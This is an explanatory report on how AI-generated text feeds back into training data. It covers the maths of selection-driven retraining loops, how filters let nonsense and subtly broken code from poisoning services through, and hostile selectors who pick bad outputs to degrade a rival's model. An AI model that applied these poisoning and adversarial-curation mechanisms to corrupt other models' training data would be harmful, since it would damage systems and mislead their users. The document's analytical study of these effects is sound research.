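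To see how many of the archived Nepenthes pages would enter a training corpus, the researchers rebuilt the filtering steps of FineWeb, the public corpus described earlier. Only 3.0 percent passed, compared with 8.7 percent of ordinary Common Crawl pages. FineWeb keeps only English text, and 28 percent of the ordinary pages were in English, so an ordinary English page had about a 31 percent chance of passing, ten times that of a Nepenthes page.

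The 3.0 percent figure does not apply to other traps. The filters kept 69.1 percent of the archived pages from the blogger's trap, more than twice the rate for ordinary English pages. Zhang and colleagues traced the high rate mainly to the pages' format, since the filters do not check whether the text makes sense.

The same weakness affects computer code. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5 percent of the Poison Fountain code samples they checked. Yet 93.6 percent of the service's code passed the filters for StarCoder2, a model trained on code, compared with 95.0 percent of real code. StarCoder2's developers took code from public repositories rather than ordinary web pages, so the poisoned code would have to appear in those repositories first.

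At least one nonsense page has entered a released corpus, FineWeb. Two of the crawls in FineWeb originally included 36 Nepenthes pages. The researchers searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36, which is about what a 3 percent survival rate would leave.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, so its effect is unknown. One page of gibberish among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to matter. Plausible code with subtle mistakes is more concerning, because a model could learn the mistakes along with the code's normal style.

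### AI agents that post on their own account

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often with access to websites and other software. If its owner lets it post online, the agent may choose the topic, write the text and publish it without anyone reading it first. The owner still sets the task, but the model makes most of the choices a human publisher normally makes.

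Other AI systems could then retrieve the post or train on it. The Jones Foods transcripts followed a similar path, except that researchers decided to publish them.

It is hard to tell how common such posts are because AI-text detectors do not show whether a person or an agent decided to publish a page. The audits of chatbot citations therefore count an agent's post and a marketer's AI-written article the same way.

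## What objective does a publisher's selection impose on a model?

In the idealised retraining loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied, choosing which outputs to keep affects the model much as deliberately training it towards a goal would. Many publishers choose what to post without ever thinking about the models that may later train on it.

### From kept drafts to the next model

Let *p*ₜ(*x*) be the probability that the model in round *t* writes the text *x*. A user asks this model for *K* drafts and keeps one. A reward function *r*(*x*) describes the user's taste and is higher for texts the user is more likely to keep. The user keeps each draft with a probability proportional to its weight, *w*(*x*) = eʳ⁽ˣ⁾.

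If one draft has weight 2 and the other has weight 1, the user keeps the heavier one two times in three. A user with a clear preference can therefore still sometimes keep the draft they like less. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling every weight would not change these odds.

Now suppose *x* is one of the *K* drafts. The chance that the user keeps it is its weight divided by the total weight of all *K* drafts. This depends on the other *K* − 1 drafts, its rivals, so we take the average over all the rivals the model might write. The text *x* could also turn up in any of the *K* positions, with probability *p*ₜ(*x*) in each, so there are *K* equal cases to add together. The probability that the user ends up keeping *x* is therefore *p*ₜ(*x*)*H*ₜ(*x*), where *H*ₜ(*x*) is the average, over *K* − 1 rivals drawn from *p*ₜ, of

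*K* × *w*(*x*) / (*w*(*x*) + total weight of the rivals).

*H* is the factor by which selection makes a text more or less common. If *H* is 1.5, the text is 1.5 times as common among the kept drafts as among everything the model writes. A user who picked at random would keep each draft with probability 1/*K*, so *H* would be 1 for every text. *H* is always below *K*, because the probability of keeping a draft can't exceed 1.

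The next model then trains only on the kept drafts. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, and Ferbach and colleagues assume that they end up matching exactly. This gives the rule for the whole loop:

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) *H*ₜ(*x*).

The new model becomes more likely to write what the user favours only because such texts are more common in its training data. It has no access to the reward function itself.

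*H* becomes simpler when *K* is large. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *K* leaves *w*(*x*) on top and the average weight of the *K* drafts below. With enough drafts, that average settles at the average weight of everything the model writes, so

*H*ₜ(*x*) ≈ *w*(*x*) / (average weight of the model's output in round *t*).

A text with twice the average weight becomes twice as common in the next model.

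### A model that sometimes advertises

Suppose a model writes promotional text 20 percent of the time and plain text otherwise. Promotional text has weight 2 and plain text has weight 1, perhaps because the users are people like the aquarium owner. The average weight is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. With large *K*, one round of selection multiplies the promotional share by 2/1.2, raising it to 33.3 percent. The average weight is then 1.33, so the next round raises the share to 50 percent, and the one after that to 66.7 percent. Each round doubles the odds of promotional to plain text, which start at 1:4.

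With *K* = 2, both drafts are promotional in 4 percent of cases and both are plain in 64 percent, so the user's taste makes no difference in these. In the other 32 percent, the user sees one draft of each kind and keeps the promotional one two times in three, which is 21.3 percent of all cases. The promotional share after one round is 4 + 21.3 = 25.3 percent.

| Round | Promotional share, large *K* | Promotional share, *K* = 2 |
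|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 38.8% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 88.2% |

The users' taste is the same in both columns. Comparing more drafts speeds up the change because a user with only two drafts often has no reason to prefer one.

### The link to training from human feedback

Developers often train models on purpose with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare answers, fit a reward function to those judgements, and train the model to earn a high reward. They also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, because a model that chases reward alone can find odd ways to score well. The training maximises

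average reward − β × (distance from the original model).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of writing a text to the original model's, averaged over the new model's output.

The model that best balances this trade-off, *p*\*, gives each text a probability proportional to its original probability times *w*(*x*)^(1/β). This is because the expression above equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of the trained model from *p*\*. That divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so no other model does as well.

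When *K* is large, each round of the selection loop multiplies a text's probability by *w*(*x*) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After *t* rounds, the probability of *x* is proportional to *p*₀(*x*) × *w*(*x*)ᵗ, where *p*₀ is the original model. This is the RLHF solution with β = 1/*t*. After three rounds in the example, promotional text has an effective weight of 2³ = 8, so its probability is again 0.2 × 8 / (0.2 × 8 + 0.8) = 66.7 percent.

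The loop therefore acts like RLHF with a penalty whose weight, β, falls every round, from 1 after the first to 0.1 after the tenth. An RLHF developer can inspect the reward function and choose β, but nobody sets either of them in the loop. The match is exact only if *K* is very large, users' tastes stay the same, and the model trains only on kept drafts. When *K* is small, the limit on *H* slows the change, which Ferbach and colleagues compare to a stronger penalty.

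### Rising reward and shrinking variety

Two of their theorems describe where the loop leads if every model trains only on kept drafts. Both assume exact training and a fixed reward function. They also assume that the reward has a ceiling and that the first model sometimes writes texts as close to that ceiling as one likes. If *w*\* is the weight of a text at the ceiling, the average weight rises each round by at least

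((*K* − 1) / *K*) × (variance of the weights) / *w*\*.

In the example with *K* = 2, the variance is 0.16, so the theorem guarantees a rise from 1.2 to at least 1.24. The actual figure is 1.253.

The formula includes the variance because selection has no effect when all drafts are equally good. The formula also explains why variety shrinks. The average cannot exceed the ceiling, so its guaranteed increases must shrink to zero, which can happen only if the variance also falls to zero. Eventually, almost everything the model writes has nearly the highest possible weight.

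The other theorem also assumes that the first model has a nonzero probability of writing texts with exactly the highest weight. The loop then converges to the first model restricted to those texts, in their original proportions. Selection therefore removes only variety that affects a text's weight. In the example, all plain text would vanish, but the ratio of articles that sell filters to articles that sell water clarifier would stay the same.

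However, the loop may take many rounds to reach its final state. If promotional text had weight 1.01 instead of 2, the large-*K* loop would need about 600 rounds to take it from 20 to 99 percent. If it had weight 0.99, the loop would eventually remove it. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that, in general, a slight change in reward can completely change the final outcome of a loop without outside data. For the next few generations of models, the size of the change per round matters more than the final state.

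### How much does human text hold back the drift?

Real developers also train on reference data, which comes from outside the loop and is usually human-written. If reference data makes up a share *ρ* of every round's training data, the rule becomes

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *ρ* × *p*ref(*x*) + (1 − *ρ*) × *p*ₜ(*x*) *H*ₜ(*x*),

where *p*ref(*x*) is the frequency of *x* in the reference data.

Suppose three quarters of each round's data is reference data, of which 20 percent is promotional. This adds 15 percentage points to the promotional share every round. With *K* = 2, selection turns a promotional share *p* into *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)/3, so the loop stops changing when

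*p* = 0.15 + 0.25 × (*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)/3).

The solution is *p* = 21.9 percent, so the promotional share rises by about two points and stays there. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the large-*K* case, which gives 25 percent.

| Reference data in each round | Final promotional share, *K* = 2 | Final promotional share, large *K* |
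|---|---|---|
| 75% | 21.9% | 25.0% |
| 50% | 26.5% | 37.0% |
| 25% | 44.7% | 62.9% |
| 10% | 75.5% | 84.4% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that reference data limits the drift but does not cancel it. If the loop starts from the reference distribution, the average weight stays above that of the reference data in every later round, unless there is no real selection, such as when all texts have the same weight. They also show that without selection, reference data can pull a model back towards the best available fit to human text.

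They also prove an upper limit on how common a text can become when *ρ* is greater than (*K* − 1)/*K*. With *K* = 2 and three quarters reference data, no text can become more than 1.5 times as common as it is in the reference data, so the promotional share could never pass 30 percent. Zhao and colleagues show that above the same threshold the loop always settles at a single point, wherever it starts. The threshold rises with *K*, so if a user chooses among four outputs, as on Midjourney, reference data would have to make up more than three quarters of the total.

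The case with three-quarters reference data loosely resembles today's web, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of Common Crawl pages contain AI text. But the theorems assume that the reference data and its share stay the same in every round. On the real web, the AI share is growing, and an archive that a developer treats as reference data already includes the selected output of earlier models. The case of a developer who adds mostly new pages would be closer to a row further down the table.

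### Adding up many publishers

So far, all users have had the same taste. Now suppose that several groups of publishers use the same model, each with its own reward function. Let *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on be the shares of the published AI text that come from each group. The published mixture is

*v*₁ × *p*ₜ(*x*) *H*₁(*x*) + *v*₂ × *p*ₜ(*x*) *H*₂(*x*) + …,

with one term for each group. Every term is the group's volume times its selected distribution. Falahati and colleagues derive an update of this form, in which the shares represent how often each preference decides what to keep. Wei and colleagues suggest a similar formula for groups of users, with weights for the groups' sizes. Treating the shares as volumes of text is an inference, but a natural one, because a model trains on texts and not on people. The relevant volume is the amount that survives into the training data.

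Volume can outweigh careful selection. Suppose content farms choose between two drafts and, as in the earlier example, mildly prefer promotional text, while careful writers compare many drafts and give promotional text one hundredth the weight of plain text. Of the content farms' text, 25.3 percent is promotional, compared with about 0.2 percent of the careful writers' text.

The promotional share would fall from 20 to 12.8 percent if each group published half of the text, but it would rise to 24.1 percent if the content farms published 95 percent, even though the careful writers have by far the stronger preference. A group that supplies 5 percent of the text can't change any share by more than five percentage points in a round, however selective it is. In this example, the promotional share rises whenever the content farms supply more than about 79 percent of the text.

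Careful selection also reduces volume. A publisher who generates 1,000 drafts and keeps the best of every ten publishes 100 texts, while a content farm that generates as many and posts everything publishes 1,000. The careful publisher supplies only about 9 percent of the combined total. Falahati and colleagues prove that volume also matters in the long run. Under certain conditions, when groups favour sharply different texts, each group's favourites end up with a share of the model's output close to *v*.

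### What each group probably rewards

None of the studies of publishers measured *r*(*x*), so the table below is an inference from how each group earns money or what it seems to want.

| Group | What *r*(*x*) probably rewards | Where most of the choosing probably happens |
|---|---|---|
| Content farms paid by ads | Covering phrases that people search for, at the lowest cost | Topics and volume |
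| Service businesses | Answering customers' questions and making the firm look competent | Topics |
| Affiliate sites and product marketers | Persuading someone to buy | Prompts and scripts |
| Social media creators paid by views | Resembling posts that recently drew clicks or views | Formats, after seeing how viewers react |
| GEO marketers | Getting chatbots to cite the page or name the brand | Prompts and wording |
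| Propaganda networks | Agreeing with a political line | Stories to copy |
| Newspapers | Filling space without causing complaints or corrections | Topics and editing |
| Hobbyists | Personal taste | Outputs |

The inference is strongest for affiliate sites and product marketers, because they are paid only when somebody buys. It is weaker for service businesses, many of which may post the first thing a chatbot gives them. None of these groups is paid directly for accuracy. Accuracy should affect *r*(*x*) only where a mistake harms the publisher, as it can harm a newspaper.

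Unlike the other goals, saving money gives a publisher no reason to prefer one of a model's drafts over another, because they all cost about the same. The publisher saves money by posting the first draft, which means *K* = 1 and *H* = 1 for every text. The simplest content farm therefore does no selection in the theorem's sense.

The theorem on rising reward also does not apply directly to the whole mixture. When *K* is large, each group's weights are divided by that group's own average, which changes each round. The groups' combined selection is therefore not equivalent to using one fixed reward function, even if every group's taste stays the same.

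### Prompts and topics

The basic theorem assumes that all drafts come from *p*ₜ, the model's ordinary mix of output, but publishers nearly always give the model a prompt. Suppose the aquarium owner asks for an article that recommends a filter, and 95 percent of the model's answers are promotional. If he always posts the first answer, 95 percent of his articles will be promotional even though he never chooses among drafts.

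Achieving the same effect through selection alone would take much more work. If the owner drew from the model's ordinary mix and kept a promotional draft whenever he got one, two drafts per article would make only 36 percent of his articles promotional. He would need 14 drafts per article to pass 95 percent.

Prompts can also add content that selection can't. Selection multiplies a text's existing probability, so a text that the model would never write on its own keeps a probability of zero in every round. But a prompt can include the name and price of a product released last week, and the model will write about it. The publisher posts the article without the prompt, so a later model trained on it learns to write such articles without those instructions.

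We can include prompts by replacing *p*ₜ(*x*) in each group's term with the distribution of texts that the model writes in response to that group's prompts. The theorem could still apply within one topic if publishers kept using the same prompts and only chose among the answers. But it does not guarantee that the average reward rises when the prompts change, and for most of the groups in the table, the choice of prompt or topic probably matters more than the choice among answers.

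### The airplane experiment

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. They first trained an image generator on 50,000 of these photographs. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, a program standing in for human users kept 2,500 of them, and the generator trained again on those. The program set each image's reward to five times the probability that it showed an airplane, as estimated by a classifier that correctly identified 92 percent of test photographs.

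Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. This agrees with the theorem, but the preference was extreme, giving an image that was certainly an airplane about 148 times the weight of one that certainly was not.

In another run, the reward depended on the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The ten classes still became more and more unequal, presumably because some classes are easier for the classifier to recognise. A publisher who selects only for polish could similarly change the mix of topics, if models write more polished text about some topics than others. When the researchers made two thirds of the training data real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

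*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same steady increase in airplanes in a separate CIFAR-10 run. Wei and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a preference that could drift slightly. Airplanes rose from about 10 percent of the output to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. With a different type of image generator, their share reached only about 59 percent after ten rounds, and three separate runs gave nearly the same result. With a preference this strong, the large-*K* formula predicts about 94 percent after a single round. Wei and colleagues attribute the slower change partly to worsening image quality, which lowered the classifier's confidence. Real training can therefore move in the direction the theorem predicts, but much more slowly.

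These experiments were much smaller and simpler than web-scale language training. Twenty rounds of Ferbach and colleagues' loop took about 22 hours on a single graphics processor. One program applied the same preference to every image, and each generator trained on its own output. On the web, many publishers with different aims post text from many models, mixed with a lot of human writing. A new round begins only when a developer trains a new model, so ten rounds could take years. Nobody knows whether publishers' preferences among drafts are closer to 2 to 1 or to 148 to 1.

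Wei and colleagues ran a test somewhat closer to the case of language, using GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. In each round, the model wrote 5,000 news-style texts, and a program that favoured sport kept 2,500 of them for further training. By the tenth round, more than 90 percent of the output was about sport, though the topic shares fluctuated between rounds. Even when the model trained only on real news with equal amounts of each topic, its output was uneven, which violates the theorem's assumption that a model exactly matches its training data.

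## What happens when several selectors want different things?

When groups of publishers each post their own picks, a text needs only one group's approval to reach the web. But a text often has to pass several selections in a row before a new model trains on it. For example, a developer decides what its chatbot learns to write, users share the answers they like, and the developer filters those shared answers before training again. The two arrangements can have opposite results even if everyone's tastes stay the same.

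### A developer and the public take turns

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop with two selectors, a developer and the public. In each round, the developer draws texts from a dataset, chooses among them with the probabilistic rule described earlier, and trains a new model on its choices. The public then uses the same rule to choose which of the new model's outputs to share or upvote, and those outputs join the dataset. Each selector's reward function stays fixed. Falahati and colleagues also assume that the original human data shrink to a negligible share of the dataset, which is far from true of today's web.

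The outcome depends on each side's favourites, the texts it rewards most. If both sides have the same favourites, the model ends up writing only those. Agreement therefore speeds up the loss of variety, which the researchers call a "consensus trap". If the favourites partly overlap, the model ends up writing only the shared ones.

Falahati and colleagues conclude that if the developer and the public have no favourites in common, the model ends up writing only the developer's favourites, and the public decides which of those survive. They attribute this to the developer choosing first. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a University of Waterloo thesis, also concludes that the order of selection is critical.

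### Does the developer's choice dominate?

For their result on opposed tastes, Falahati and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that each new model exactly matches the texts the developer selected, and that the developer's next batch resembles that model's output. Taken literally, this would leave the public with no influence, because its reward function is never used to calculate the next model. All the developer's favourites would survive, including those the public dislikes, so the result for overlapping tastes would fail too.

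The alternative is to let the developer's next selection start from what the public kept. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the same choice rule. If each side compares many texts at a time, the developer's selection multiplies a text's probability by its weight, *w*D(*x*), and the public's selection multiplies the result by *w*P(*x*). Each weight is *e* raised to the power of that side's reward, so multiplying the weights adds the rewards. After *t* rounds, the probability of *x* is proportional to

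*q*₀(*x*) × e^(*t* × (*r*D(*x*) + *r*P(*x*))),

where *q*₀ is the starting distribution. The loop favours the texts with the highest sum of the two rewards. Multiplication gives the same answer in either order, so neither side has priority.

Suppose a developer prefers dry reference articles, the public prefers jokes, and both quite like lively explainers.

| Kind of text | Developer's weight | Public's weight | Product | Share at start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
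|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry reference article | 8 | 1 | 8 | 33.3% | 25.0% | 2.9% |
| Lively explainer | 4 | 4 | 16 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 94.1% |
| Joke | 1 | 8 | 8 | 33.3% | 25.0% | 2.9% |

According to the theorem for opposed tastes, only dry reference articles survive. But when both the public's and the developer's selections count, lively explainers take over, although they are neither's favourite. The outcome also depends on how strong each preference is. If the public's weight for jokes were 32 instead of 8, jokes would win, even though the developer likes them least.

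In this version, the claim that the developer dominates fails, but the paper's other two results hold because a text that is a favourite of both sides also has the highest possible sum.

Selecting first gives a small advantage when people compare few texts. Suppose half the texts are the developer's favourites and half are the public's, and each side prefers its own by 2 to 1. If each choice is between two texts, the developer raises the share of its favourites from 50 to 58.3 percent, and the public then lowers it to 50.2 percent. That leaves a small gain, and over many rounds the developer's favourites come to dominate. If they start below about 46 percent, the public's favourites dominate instead.

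The paper's experiments are inconclusive. In one simulation, the texts were points on a plane, and the developer and the public each favoured the points inside their own circle. When the circles didn't overlap, the points gathered in the part of the developer's circle that the public liked best. However, the nearest points of the two circles have the same total reward, so this outcome is also consistent with the sum rule.

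Falahati and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia sentences, with selectors who cared only about length. When the developer and the public wanted different lengths, the average settled at around four words. The public wanted five or six words, but the paper gives the developer's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. If the developer wanted one to three, the average is a compromise outside both ranges, which supports the sum rule. If the developer wanted three to four, the average is close to what the developer wanted, which supports the theorem.

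A developer can still dominate by refusing some texts outright. A text that the developer's filter always rejects has a weight of zero, which public enthusiasm can't offset. The public can do the same by never posting a text. Falahati and colleagues' model rules out such vetoes because it gives every text a positive weight.

### The impossibility theorem

Falahati and colleagues also prove that a loop of this kind can't have three attractive properties at once if the two sides' favourites differ:

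- Texts that only one side counts among its favourites survive, for both sides.
- Both sides have equal influence, so swapping their tastes would not change the outcome.
- The outcome doesn't depend on what the first model wrote.

In the example with three kinds of text, the two sides have equal influence. Lively explainers take over from any starting mix, but both sides' favourites disappear. A developer who wanted to keep both would have to give one side more influence or accept that the first model's habits persist.

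Falahati and colleagues present this as a limit on every loop that uses their choice rule, but it doesn't cover loops in which a text needs only one side's approval. Their *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* studies such a loop, where a randomly chosen side picks each text. Suppose there are only two kinds of text, each side prefers its own by 2 to 1, and each side picks half of the texts, choosing each from many candidates. If the first kind starts at 20 percent, it rises to 22.2 percent after one round. If it starts at 80 percent, it falls to 77.8 percent. Either way, it eventually settles at 50 percent, so this loop has all three properties. With only two candidates per choice, the opposed tastes cancel and the shares stay where they started, so the outcome again depends on the first model.

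Compromises also do much worse when either side's approval is enough. With the weights in the table, lively explainers would fall from 33.3 to 21.7 percent after five rounds and eventually disappear, leaving an even split of dry articles and jokes. They would survive if both sides gave them a weight of 5 instead of 4.

Falahati and colleagues give a condition that guarantees both sides' favourites survive, provided that all other texts die out. Each side's share of the choices must exceed the weight it gives the other side's favourites divided by the weight it gives its own. Suppose one group makes 30 percent of the choices, and each group gives the other's favourites a tenth of the weight it gives its own. The smaller group's favourites then make up between 22 and 33 percent of the output. If that group made only 5 percent of the choices, the guarantee would no longer apply.

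Any publisher on the web can post a text, so publishers' choices add up. The text must then pass a developer's filter, so its overall chances are multiplied by its chance of passing. Divisive texts can therefore do well among publishers but still lose to compromises if the filter strongly favours compromises.

### People with mixed tastes

Zhao and colleagues studied people who disagree with one another and choose inconsistently. They add a random term to the reward for each text to represent the taste or mood of whoever judges it. When people choose among many drafts, the loop then favours the texts with the highest average weight across people.

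Averaging the weights can favour divisive texts. Suppose half of the people have the developer's tastes from the table and half have the public's. Dry articles and jokes each have an average weight of 4.5, so they beat lively explainers, which average 4. The explainers win when each text must please both groups in turn, because the weights are then multiplied. One very high weight raises an average a lot, but it can't offset a very low weight in a product.

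Reference data makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in taste. To show this, Zhao and colleagues assume that the random term varies in the same way for every text, which fits changes in mood better than texts that divide people. The reference share must also exceed the earlier threshold of (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is half when people choose between two drafts. With two drafts, if three quarters of each round's training data is reference data, a change of about 10 percent in the weights can move the share of any kind of text by at most 2.5 percentage points. If 60 percent is reference data, the limit rises to 10 points.

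These results are theorems, with no accompanying experiment. Their least realistic assumption is that an independent judge evaluates each draft. When one person compares several drafts, the same taste applies to all of them, so the average weight no longer exactly determines the outcome. The assumption fits social media somewhat better, because different people see different posts.

### Hostile selectors

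Some selectors may deliberately choose what other users dislike. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival's next model learns from those outputs.

Let *φ* be the hostile share of selectors, *w*(*x*) the weight that ordinary users give a text, and *u*(*x*) the weight that hostile ones give it. With many drafts per choice, the researchers' update rule implies that the average of *w* changes in one round by

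(1 − *φ*) × Var(*w*) / mean(*w*) + *φ* × Cov(*w*, *u*) / mean(*u*).

The variance, Var(*w*), measures how much ordinary users' weights differ between texts. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *u*), is positive if hostile users tend to favour the same texts as ordinary users, and negative if they tend to favour texts that ordinary users disfavour. The average keeps rising if the covariance is positive, but it can fall if the covariance is negative and the hostile group is large enough or has strong enough preferences.

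Suppose half of a model's output is good, and ordinary users prefer good output by 2 to 1. Hostile users who prefer bad output by 2 to 1 must make up more than half of the selectors to push the good share of selected output below half. If they prefer bad output by 10 to 1, about 29 percent is enough. The closer ordinary users come to choosing at random, the fewer hostile users this takes.

Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs from the airplane experiment. Their simulated users liked airplanes best and trucks least, with rewards ranging from 10 for airplanes to 1 for trucks. In each round, an image generator made 50,000 images and trained on the 25,000 that were selected. To model hostile selection, they reversed 20 percent of the comparisons that described users' tastes, choosing the ones whose reversal would do the most damage.

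With the targeted reversals, the generator mostly made images from the least popular classes, such as horses and ships, instead of airplanes. The average reward after one round was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack. An equal mix of all ten classes would score 5.5, so the attacks cancelled most or all of the first round's gain. Random reversals did much less harm, though the results varied between runs. The targeted attack also lowered the reward steadily on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

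Adding real photographs moved the output back towards the mix of classes in those photographs, but not towards what users wanted. Wei and Zhang count this as a failed defence. A developer who wanted the next model to reflect human data rather than any group's selection would see it as closer to a success.

The attacker in these experiments knows what share of its changes will succeed, but a hostile publisher on the open web can't tell which pages will pass a developer's filters. It also competes with a huge amount of other text, most of it from people with no interest in the attack.

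### Tastes that follow the model

People's tastes may also shift towards what models already produce. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased AI writing assistants changed users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. Their mathematical model uses one list of numbers to describe a text's features, such as topic or tone, and a similar list to describe what users want. The more closely the two lists match, the higher the text's reward. After each round, users' preferences move a fraction *β* of the way towards the average features of the new AI model's output.

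This creates a feedback loop. If a model writes many jokes, users get used to jokes and choose more of them, and the next model writes even more. Without reference data, the loop can settle on any single text, which is then all the model writes and all users want. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop will settle on a text with a large enough early lead, provided no other text has the same features.

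The theorem requires a very large lead, so it doesn't show that a slight early lead is enough. If the text shares no features with any other, it must already make up more than 87.5 percent of the output, and users' preferences must already be close to it.

In the CIFAR-10 run described earlier, airplanes took over. The generator started with roughly equal numbers of each class, but the simulated users already preferred airplanes. When they started out preferring cats, cats took over instead. Users' preferences moved only 1 percent of the way towards the output in each round, so about 82 percent of the original preference remained after 20 rounds. A fixed preference would probably have given much the same result. Lock-in was similar at the other speeds the researchers tried, which also suggests that the drift in preferences was not the main cause.

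Enough reference data prevents lock-in, so the loop reaches the same result regardless of its starting point. When 90 percent of the images in each round were real photographs, the classes stayed close to equal whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. At 50 percent, four of the less popular classes each fell to 6 to 8 percent after 20 rounds, compared with 10 percent in the photographs.

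The theorem itself demands far more. Its condition is

*η* × (*L*p + 2*L*w) < 1,

where *η* is the share of model output in the training data. *L*p and *L*w limit how strongly one round can respond to changes in the model's output and in users' preferences, and both grow very quickly as users become choosier. At the setting in the experiment, the condition allows less than one generated image in ten billion. Even if users never preferred one image to another by more than about 7 to 1, it would require more than 99.7 percent reference data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these limits describe the worst case. The experiments are a better guide to how much reference data helps, but they cover only small models.

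The least realistic assumption is that all users share one changing taste and that only one model's output changes it. People on the web read text from many models and human writers, which could slow the drift in taste or push it in different directions.

### Models that train on each other's output

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mixture of real data, unselected model output and output that people selected. Some of the model output comes from the other model. The paper proves that both models stabilize if the share of real data is high enough, then examines what happens if people select more of the training data for one of them.

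Selecting more heavily can make that model worse by its own users' standards, even if every selected text is an improvement. Suppose users care only about accuracy, and the articles they select are one point more accurate but one point less detailed. A second model learns from these articles, makes more mistakes because they contain less detail, and passes those mistakes back to the first model. In each round, half of any change in detail comes back as a change in accuracy. Half of any change in accuracy comes back as a change in detail, along with 60 percent of the previous change in detail.

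The first model's accuracy is one point higher after the first round, but the gain shrinks to half a point after the second round and is gone after the seventh. Accuracy eventually settles two thirds of a point below where it started. Selection still adds a point every round, but the loss of detail returns and outweighs that gain.

These numbers are invented because the paper's example has a flaw. The paper calculates that more selection would lower a text model's score once that model and an image model had settled. With the paper's numbers, though, the two models would never settle, because each pass through both makes some differences about 1.6 times as large. The example above does settle, so the mechanism itself is sound.

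Zhang and colleagues show that more selection is certain to help if the selected data move a model in a direction close enough to what its users want. The stronger the feedback from the other model, the closer this match must be.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment with two image generators, one generator's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool colours. The researchers raised the selected share of the first generator's training data from 50 to 60 percent. Its images then pleased its own users more if at most 30 percent of its generated data came from the other model, but became worse if that share was larger. The researchers attribute this to the conflict between the two groups' tastes. Selected data can therefore do harm when they reflect someone else's preferences, which is a simpler mechanism than the feedback in the accuracy example.

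The researchers also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, one to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Each copy trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each improved on the kind of text the other normally handled. A developer may therefore see little effect from selection when testing a model on material unlike its training data.

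The theory compares models only after they have stopped changing, and they stop only if each developer repeats the same training recipe every round. Real developers change their models, data sources and filters with each release, so the web may never reach the end states the theory describes.

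## What do search engines, crawlers and filters let through?

A group of publishers affects the next model only through the text that the developer trains on, which may be a small and unrepresentative part of what the group posts. A crawler first has to save a page, and the developer's filters then have to accept it. The developer may also train on some pages several times. A group's weight in training is therefore

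pages posted × chance of being crawled × chance of passing the filters × repetitions in training.

The chance of passing the filters refers only to pages the crawler saved. A fuller version would also multiply by average page length, since models train on words.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Group | AI pages posted | Crawled | Pass the filters | Repetitions | Weight | Share of pages posted | Share of weight |
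|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content farms | 1,000,000 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 10,000 | 75.8% | 40% |
| Small businesses | 300,000 | 20% | 5% | 1 | 3,000 | 22.7% | 12% |
| Newspapers | 20,000 | 50% | 30% | 4 | 12,000 | 1.5% | 48% |

The newspapers post 1.5 percent of the AI pages but supply almost half of the weight. If the filters accepted 20 percent of the content farms' pages instead of 10 percent, the farms' share of the weight would rise from 40 to 57 percent, the same as if they had posted twice as many pages.

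Even fairly lenient filters remove most pages when a developer applies several in a row. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) followed web pages with comments through three filtering steps. Simple rules kept 28.8 percent of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of the pages still left, so only 5.5 percent passed all three.

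Repeating text can also greatly change a group's weight in the training data. *GneissWeb* describes TxT360, a public corpus that had about 5 trillion tokens after cleaning and more than 15 trillion after its makers repeated text. Some developers also train in two stages, first on a broad corpus and then on a smaller one of higher quality. A page with a high quality score can therefore gain twice, by passing the filter and by appearing again in the second stage.

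### AI text in search results

Common Crawl chooses pages by their links, not their search rank, so search engines are not in the formula. But a good search rank brings a page links that guide crawlers and income that pays for more pages.

In 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions. For 63.5 percent of the questions, at least one of the top 20 results led to a site with mostly AI text, and for 43.8 percent, at least one of the top 10 did. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* seems to contradict this. Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search phrases in June 2025 and classified 86 percent of the articles as human-written and 14 percent as AI-generated.

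Both findings can be true because He and Govindan counted searches, while Graphite counted articles. If each of 20 results had an independent 14 percent chance of being AI-generated, 95 percent of searches would return at least one AI-generated result. The Bing figure is lower partly because He and Govindan could classify only about three in ten of the sites Bing returned.

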